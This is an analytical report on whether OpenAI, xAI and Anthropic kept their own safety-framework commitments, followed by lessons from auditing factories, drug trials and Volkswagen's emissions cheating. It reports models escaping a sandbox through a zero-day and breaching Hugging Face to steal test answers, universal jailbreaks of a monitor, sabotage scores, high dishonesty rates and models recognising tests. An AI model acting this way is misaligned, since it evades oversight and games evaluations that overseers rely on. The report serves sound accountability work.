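Comparing documents works when an earlier document sets out what a later one should contain. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help with chemical weapons, and its safety report has no such result, anyone can spot the gap. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A comparison can establish that the model card was missing, but not whether xAI had run the tests or why it published nothing.

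A developer can hide a gap between its framework and its report by revising the framework without announcing the change. Suppose it deletes a promise to test whether its model can help with chemical weapons, leaves the deletion out of its changelog, and then publishes a report without that test. The report would match the current framework, and only someone who had kept the old version would know that the test was missing. Archiving every version is therefore a useful protection against this kind of gaming, and it takes little effort.

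An archive doesn't help if the developer never promised to run a particular test. If its framework commits it only to "appropriate evaluations", it can run five tests, publish only the two good results, announce every revision and still earn a high grade for transparency. An outsider would need unpublished records, such as the developer's test logs, to learn about the other three tests.

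## Disputed reports by named developers

Test logs rarely become public, so people who accuse a developer of breaking its own rules usually rely on a published promise and a later document or event that seems to contradict it. Readers can compare the promise with the conduct for six accusations against OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, because enough of the text is public.

In the table, conduct is a *breach* if it contradicted the text in force at the time, and *permitted discretion* if that text allowed it. A dispute is *unsettled* if its outcome depends on an ambiguous phrase or on records that only the developer holds.

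| Developer and subject | Alleged conduct | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Released a model without safeguards that its framework required | Unsettled |
| OpenAI, the models that hacked Hugging Face | Did not treat them as Critical | Unsettled |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty | Breach |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Published the model card only after release | Unsettled |
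| Anthropic, security for Claude Opus 4 | Narrowed a security standard about a week before applying it | Permitted discretion |
| Anthropic, the next safety level | Dropped a promise to define it in advance | Permitted discretion |

### Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires several things when a model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", that is, heavy use of the model by OpenAI's own staff. The risk, according to a neighbouring column of the same table, is that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction), compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column doesn't mention long-range autonomy.

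OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) announced that the company would treat this coding model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a launch. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of such models for five months, but asynchronously, so it could flag a harmful action only afterwards. It acknowledged that this fell short of what a report on safeguards for internal deployment would need.

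The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). It argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also thought OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

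OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had already written in the system card that it "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

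The framework's wording better supports the Midas Project's view that the rule doesn't depend on autonomy, because the autonomy condition appears only in the description of the risk. OpenAI's best textual argument is that the framework's list of research topics requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That provision would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating were enough by itself, but it would still matter for the biological and self-improvement categories, so it doesn't rule out the stricter reading. In its summary of the framework, ailabwatch wrote that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

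It is harder to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and used proxies such as Terminal-Bench. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks even after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks, and it failed the hardest evasion scenarios.

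To settle the dispute, an auditor would need the full proxy results, the extent of internal use, the drafts of the 2025 framework and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group. The drafts would show whether OpenAI's narrower meaning predated the model. Even this evidence might not be enough, because there is no agreed way to interpret an unclear safety framework, such as the rule courts often use to read an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute is unsettled, though OpenAI has the weaker case on the text.

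### The Critical threshold after the Hugging Face breach

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

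In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an internal test environment. The models used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High, one level below Critical.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted several specialists who thought the models appeared to have met the Critical standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked independently over a weekend, trying different attacks and chaining several zero-days. He conceded that the standard's wording leaves room for dispute, because the flaws they exploited may not have included the most severe kind. This concession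 affects only the first test. For the second, it remains unclear whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack strategy was new.

OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. OpenAI later wrote that immediately after the incident it had paused some use of frontier models in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. It also said that meeting higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause was a sacrifice, but narrower than the halt to further development that the framework prescribes for a Critical model.

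The breach also weakened OpenAI's February defence. Models that reportedly worked by themselves for days seem to have long-range autonomy, so GPT-5.6's High rating should have triggered misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. The breach is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

The public text alone is not enough to settle this dispute. The relevant records are the models' activity logs, the exact goal the test gave them, evidence of how well Hugging Face had defended its systems, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice in July. An auditor could compare that advice with the reasoning behind Astra's Critical rating in September to check whether OpenAI had applied the threshold consistently.

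### xAI's limit on dishonesty

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework that set an unusually clear criterion for deploying a system. The system's dishonesty rate had to be "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. MASK questions a model in a situation where lying would be advantageous, asks for its belief in a separate setting, and counts the first answer as dishonest if it contradicts that belief. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day, reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4, achieved with the help of a standing instruction to be honest.

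Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which the company released anyway. Chance can't explain the excess, because with 1,000 questions the 95% margin of error around that score is about 2.8 percentage points.

The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had exceeded its limit without directly saying so. Gallagher made a similar complaint on behalf of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

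xAI gave its reasons in the model card. It didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so it thought the score raised no serious concerns at present. It also suggested that its safety training may have raised the rate, by teaching the model to answer every query that didn't show a clear intent to do something prohibited.

This is an argument for an exemption, but xAI's framework has no exemption for coding models. The introduction refers to thresholds that xAI "may utilize", and a lawyer could try to argue that this wording covers the case. But the deployment criterion itself is unconditional, so the release was a breach. Gallagher argues that coding agents may pose a greater risk of loss of control because they act as well as talk. xAI could reply that it ran MASK without the software that turns the model into an agent, so the score may not predict how the model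 behaves when it writes code.

The breach doesn't show that the model was dangerous. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by a critic who objected to the breach, says that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The breach is also a poor example of gaming, since xAI itself published the number that revealed it. That number is enough to establish the breach, but an auditor could use the release records to find out who waived the limit and whether they did so before the launch.

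xAI (2025) kept the same limit in its December 2025 framework, written to comply with SB 53. The law took effect the next month, so a similar release could now be illegal. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. She calls this an honesty rate but apparently means dishonesty. If so, the model passed. But the margin of error on 1,000 questions is about three points, so the score doesn't establish that the true rate is below 50%.

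### The late model card for Grok 4

xAI's August framework also deals with publication. The company "may publish" several kinds of information, and one item on the list is to share leading benchmark results "with relevant audiences" upon major releases. An earlier draft, which Gallagher describes as consisting largely of placeholders, dates from February 2025.

Stelling and colleagues complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card. The card xAI later published is consistent with this, because it describes versions of the model that customers could already use. xAI gave no reason in the card for the timing.

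An auditor would have to establish which text was in force at launch, when xAI ran each test and who received the results. If xAI finished the tests before release and showed the results to a government tester, it could claim to have kept its promise, since "relevant audiences" need not include the public. If it ran the tests only after release, it released the model without knowing how it would score, which is much worse than publishing late. The card doesn't show which of these happened, so the dispute is unsettled.

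### Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-3 includes a security standard for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Until May 2025, the only people the policy explicitly excluded from this standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whom Anthropic didn't have to be able to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). About a week later, it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

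Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it. They noted that the new exclusion covered any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It said in its launch announcement that it was using ASL-3 as a precaution, which its policy allows when it isn't sure whether a model needs the higher standard. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon have to take this step.

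The policy allowed Anthropic to amend the standard, and the company disclosed both the change and its direction. The precaution argument still doesn't fully address the critics' objection, because when Anthropic told the public that Opus 4 had ASL-3 protection, ASL-3 required less than it had two weeks before.

Three pieces of evidence are missing: a security assessment against the old footnote, the number of employees each version excludes, and the date someone first proposed the amendment. The new wording made no practical difference if Anthropic already met the old standard, but the change would look much worse if Anthropic had failed an internal check in early May and then rewritten the footnote.

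### The promise to define ASL-4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the version in force when Anthropic launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 contained no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out a need for the ASL-4 Standard.

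An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Since that revision, Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as names for increasingly strict sets of protections, and it no longer has to define the later levels in advance.

Anthropic had some basis for ruling out ASL-4. In March 2025, it had specified which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 protection, and it could test for those before deciding what the stronger protection would be. But the 2023 promise was worth making because it would have forced the company to define the next level before needing it, and a list of capabilities is only part of that definition.

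The policy in force in May 2025 allowed Anthropic to launch the model, so this too was permitted discretion. A promise about a future event gives outsiders little protection if the company can withdraw the promise before the event. An auditor with the records behind the 2024 revision could check whether Anthropic dropped this promise deliberately or lost it while restructuring the document, and whether an unpublished draft of ASL-4 existed.

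### Bad news that developers published themselves

All three developers have also published results unfavourable to themselves. The system card at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute has many examples. OpenAI rated the model High without definitive evidence that it had reached that threshold. OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a model can't look less capable by refusing.

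OpenAI reported failures of its safeguards in the same card. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks to get past one of its automated monitors. They found six that worked on all six sample requests and 14 that worked on at least four. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Apollo, the outside evaluator, instructed the model to sabotage AI research tasks and scored it 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient, but it published enough unfavourable evidence for readers to disagree.

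Astra's Critical rating was potentially more burdensome, because it carries the framework's harshest consequence. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all agentic uses of Astra, including training and evaluation, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways in which it had not met the letter of its own requirements:

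- It finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks that the policy specified without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could have required.
- It left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, it didn't design its tests to establish the safety margin in the policy, a sixfold buffer in scale.

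Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than a minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy. For example, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that hurried elicitation produces worse tests. That may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the deadline at the same time as it admitted missing it.

Anthropic has also published more than its policy required. The policy called for a written case on misalignment risks only once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but it didn't want to rely solely on that judgement, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

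Some of these disclosures are better evidence of candour than others. OpenAI could not easily have kept the Hugging Face breach secret, because the victim was another company. A Critical rating may also advertise a model's power to customers who want it for cyberdefence. The missed deadline and the missing elicitation are stronger evidence, since outsiders were unlikely to discover either. Yet a company that admits small faults may find it easier to hide large ones, because readers come to assume it would disclose those too.

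### Why the known cases give no rate

Most of these disputes arose because a developer published a commitment and then published something that seemed to conflict with it. If xAI had not published its MASK score, it would still have broken the same rule, but nobody outside the company would have known. If two developers each exceed their own limits in one of ten tests, and one publishes all ten results while the other publishes none, only the first will attract a complaint.

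DeepSeek and Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute gave an F for their safety frameworks, don't appear in any of the six disputes. Their absence isn't evidence that they report more honestly than OpenAI, because a company that has never published a framework can't break one.

Counting these cases wouldn't show how often developers game their safety reports, even if every case were a clear example of gaming, because nobody knows what share of gaming outsiders catch. Suppose outsiders have caught gaming in five of 100 published reports. If they catch half of all gaming, developers gamed about ten of the reports. If they catch one case in 20, developers gamed all 100.

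The choice of cases also depends on what observers track. Gallagher writes that the Midas Project has found a consistent pattern of safety commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model. But the group tracks policy changes and violations, so it would probably have no record of a model that a developer quietly delayed because it failed a test. To estimate how often commitments give way, a researcher would also need to know how often they held.

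Some accusations also rest on too little evidence to classify. Gallagher suspects Google of offering a new model for a week under the name of an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, while relying on the safety evaluation of an older model. Gallagher infers this mainly from a jump in a benchmark score and the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro seven days later. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the updated version ran on the older model and that the company had conducted additional safety evaluations. Google's deployment records would quickly show which model the updated version ran on.

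### Favourable wording and motive

OpenAI's reading of its framework allowed it to release GPT-5.3-Codex on schedule, and Anthropic's amended footnote made its security standard easier to meet. A developer gaming its reports would make choices like these, but so would one whose staff sincerely found the convenient reading more natural, or one correcting a rule it had drafted badly.

According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing some thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He also said that he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, but he has an interest in saying that Anthropic's judgements were reasonable, and outsiders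 can't check whether they were.

An auditor could learn more from many decisions than from one. It could list every ambiguous rule or test result that a developer's safety committee dealt with in a year, and count how often the committee chose the interpretation that made a release easier. If an unbiased committee made ten choices, each between two equally plausible readings, the chance that it would choose the convenient one every time is about 1 in 1,000. Published disputes can't be used for this count, because people complain about convenient readings and rarely about the others. OpenAI made an inconvenient choice and a convenient one for GPT-5.3-Codex, when it gave the model a High rating on uncertain evidence and then interpreted the consequences of that rating narrowly.

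A lopsided count would be evidence of bias, but bias can be unconscious. Proving intent would still require internal records, such as a memo in which staff endorsed the stricter reading and a reply in which someone told them to find another.

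## How manipulated reporting was caught in other industries

Proof of intent usually requires a company's internal records, but outsiders in other industries have caught false or selective reporting without them. In India, researchers sent engineers to repeat factory auditors' measurements. In the United States, one team compared published drug trials with a regulator's files, and another tested diesel cars on ordinary roads instead of in a laboratory. These methods relied on things AI safety testing mostly lacks, such as legal limits, a complete register of tests, and products that stay the same for years.

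### Repeating the auditor's measurements

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The auditor visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertifies auditors every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

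Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative. There were already signs that the existing system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which lasted two years and changed four things:

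- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the *back-checks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

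The other 240 plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, engineers also made surprise back-checks at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each system with the engineers' measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the back-checks fell in that band, and 59% were above the limit. The back-checks rule out two innocent explanations that the clustering alone leaves open. Factories might have aimed just below the limit to spend less on filters, or a friendly regulator might have set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just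 below the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than the quality of the participating firms.

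Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut pollution were mainly the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

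A second team could back-check an AI developer's tests in much the same way. Repeating a test would be easier than at a factory, where emissions vary from day to day, because the team could test a stored copy of exactly the same model months later. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and the second team would likewise have to copy the developer's harness, budget and scoring rules. Otherwise, a gap between the two results would be weak evidence of misreporting, because two honest teams can get very different results if they use different methods. METR's estimates for the same model, for example, were 11 hours and over 270 hours. A back-check using the developer's methods would catch a developer that misreported a score, but not one that chose a weak test.

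Clustering is also hard to detect in AI, because it only shows up across many reports against the same numerical limit. xAI's limit on dishonesty is one of the few such limits, and one score just below it, Grok 4.1 Thinking's apparent 49%, isn't enough to show clustering. Even accurate reports might not change what developers do. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down for their emissions, whereas SB 53 sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities.

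### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiment in Gujarat is unusually strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system. It can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, since the researchers introduced them together. The bonuses may have contributed, because reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when they began. But the bonus scheme started at the same time for every auditor in the new system, so something else could have caused the jump.

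Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes probably depended on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If their work is checked but plants still choose them, auditors can win clients with a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The old system's three-year limit fits this argument, because it forced plants to change auditors but let them pick another lenient one.

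In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. They cite some evidence from credit ratings that who does the hiring matters. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if agencies went easy on valuable clients.

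*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit failure at Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before it collapsed. Andersen therefore risked losing its consulting fees as well as its audit fee if it upset Enron, and it could end up auditing work it had helped design. The United States later restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

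The other failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position when they judge whether their employer's new model has crossed a threshold. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI auditors must be genuinely independent.

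These two cases are weaker evidence than the experiment. People study Enron and Boeing because they failed, and nobody knows how many auditors with similar conflicts did honest work. Brundage and colleagues themselves call commercial aviation's safety record exceptional. Reputation can also give auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, although this wasn't enough to prevent false readings.

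For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also call for "urgently" exploring how auditors could depend less on payments from the companies they audit. Another proposal is to create a body that inspects AI auditors, modelled on the existing US body for financial auditors. The US body's inspections have repeatedly found auditors who treat audits as checklists and risk missing systemic problems, so inspecting auditors isn't a complete solution either.

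Random assignment would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the experiment's first year, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities, and a new auditor would need time to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A central fund could pay auditors even if there were only a handful, but back-checks require a second competent team with no stake in pleasing the developer. Gujarat used engineering colleges whose certificates covered a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors for clients. Government institutes or universities could perhaps do the back-checks for AI.

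### A complete list of drug trials

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. It must register every trial it intends to use as evidence and state beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using that method and hand over the raw data. The company therefore can't quietly drop a bad trial from its application, or decide which result matters after seeing the data.

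*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with articles in medical journals. The researchers looked for an article about each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged some trials "questionable" rather than clearly positive or negative, usually because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several others.

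| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive (38 of 74). In the journals, 94% looked positive (48 of 51).

Missing trials explain only about half of that gap, and relabelling explains the rest. If the journals had described the 11 relabelled trials as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. Each of the 11 articles highlighted a favourable result as if it had been the main one. Nine omitted the result for the measure the company had chosen beforehand, and the other two gave it less prominence. To catch this, Turner and colleagues needed to know both that each trial had taken place and what it had set out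 to measure.

The drugs worked better than a placebo, but their average benefit was about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data (0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31). The comparison couldn't establish whether companies had chosen not to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Journal rejection can't explain results missing from an AI developer's system cards, because the developer publishes the cards itself. If it ran five tests and reported two, it alone chose which to report, although an outsider still wouldn't know why.

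Selective publication isn't equally common for all types of drugs. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, a similar comparison, found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished and found no statistically significant link between a trial's outcome and whether it was published.

The FDA had this information all along. Doctors didn't know that the missing trials existed, so they couldn't do what the disclosure models predict and treat a missing trial as bad news. For eight of the 12 drugs, the researchers relied on paper copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. A confidential register of AI tests could have the same weakness. It would help the regulator that held it, but it wouldn't help readers of safety reports spot omissions.

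Trial registration has since become public. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately described 7 of the 15 trials (47%) that the FDA didn't consider positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs.

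The new rules probably helped, but lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have caused some of the improvement anyway. The numbers are also small, and five of the eight trials that still went missing or appeared in misleading form were of a single drug. Enforcement was weak, and by the time of the 2022 follow-up, companies and other sponsors had accrued more than $5 billion in fines that the government hadn't collected. Both studies looked at whether drugs work, so they don't show that reporting of harms improved, and AI safety reports are about harms.

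An AI register would reveal the three missing biology tests if it listed all five in advance, along with the measure the developer had chosen for each. But it would have to deal with several differences between AI tests and drug trials. A company would struggle to run a drug trial secretly, because a trial takes months and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score, and then decide whether to register a "new" test with the same questions. Developers also run many informal tests while training a model, and someone would have to decide which of them must be registered. Finally, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the evidence is inadequate, whereas SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve an AI model.

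### Diesel cars outside the laboratory

Volkswagen's emissions cheating came to light after engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on public roads. The official US test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned the road tests and expected them to show that American diesels were clean. Schuett and colleagues cite the cheating as an example of the danger of precise rules.

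On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met it on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes. It served as a control, showing that ordinary driving and portable instruments didn't necessarily produce high readings.

The discrepancy alone didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. Federal and state regulators then told Volkswagen they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained why. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to recognise the official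 test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It switched on the full emissions controls only when those clues matched the test.

The road test worked because it removed the clues that Volkswagen's software used to recognize a test. Volkswagen was like the simulated firm that behaves well only in the rounds it knows the auditor will check, so more tests on the rollers would have produced more passes. Outsiders could show that emissions were far too high, but they couldn't prove intent. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators threatened to keep its new cars off the market.

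The equivalent for AI is to watch a model in ordinary use, or to imitate ordinary use so closely that the model can't distinguish the two. OpenAI has compared tests with real use, but it was studying its own models. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its cars to recognise the test, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A gap between its behaviour in tests and in real use would therefore be even weaker evidence of intent.

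Anyone could buy a Jetta and take it away to test. Outsiders can also download some AI models and test them independently, but many of the most capable models run only on the developer's computers. The developer could change the model between two tests, or treat a known tester's account differently from a customer's. A tester could avoid special treatment by using ordinary accounts, but requests for help with a biological weapon would probably trigger the safeguards and might get the accounts banned. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers who test this way in good faith. That protection wouldn't help with models that the developer uses only internally, such as the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face breach.

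The engineers could also compare their readings with a numerical limit. No reasonable interpretation of it would have excused a reading 35 times the limit. A threshold like OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance has no number attached, so an outside tester who got alarming answers from a model could still face a long argument about whether the answers crossed it.

Both discoveries came late. Turner and colleagues published their comparison in 2008, more than 11 years after the FDA had approved half of the drugs in it. Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars in the United States for about five years when the engineers tested them on the road. The results were useful even then, because doctors still prescribed the drugs and people still drove the cars. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model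 or the software around it. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

Such an expiry rule would stop a developer from citing an old favourable audit for a changed model, but it wouldn't preserve evidence against the developer. California's regulator could retest the Volkswagens a year after the first results appeared, and the second round of tests made the company's excuses untenable. An outsider who finds a similar discrepancy in an AI model might be unable to retest it unless the developer has to keep a copy of every version it releases.

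## What outside reviewers of AI developers have been able to check

An auditor who works with a developer's consent can get things that outsiders can't, such as stored versions of a model, test logs and internal messages. But the developer can set terms for what the auditor sees and publishes, and those terms limit what the audit can prove.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit can give in its conclusions about an AI developer. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could establish very firmly that a developer's safeguards are poor.

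| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of safety decisions; interviews across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
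| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and internal messages about safety | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records of all computing and short-notice visits to facilities | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain.

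An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads the documents the company provides and interviews a few key staff. This can uncover abilities that show up in standard tests, obvious mismatches between the company's policies and its documents, and basic failures of its safeguards. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. It would miss abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out, systems the company didn't mention, and anything the company hid.

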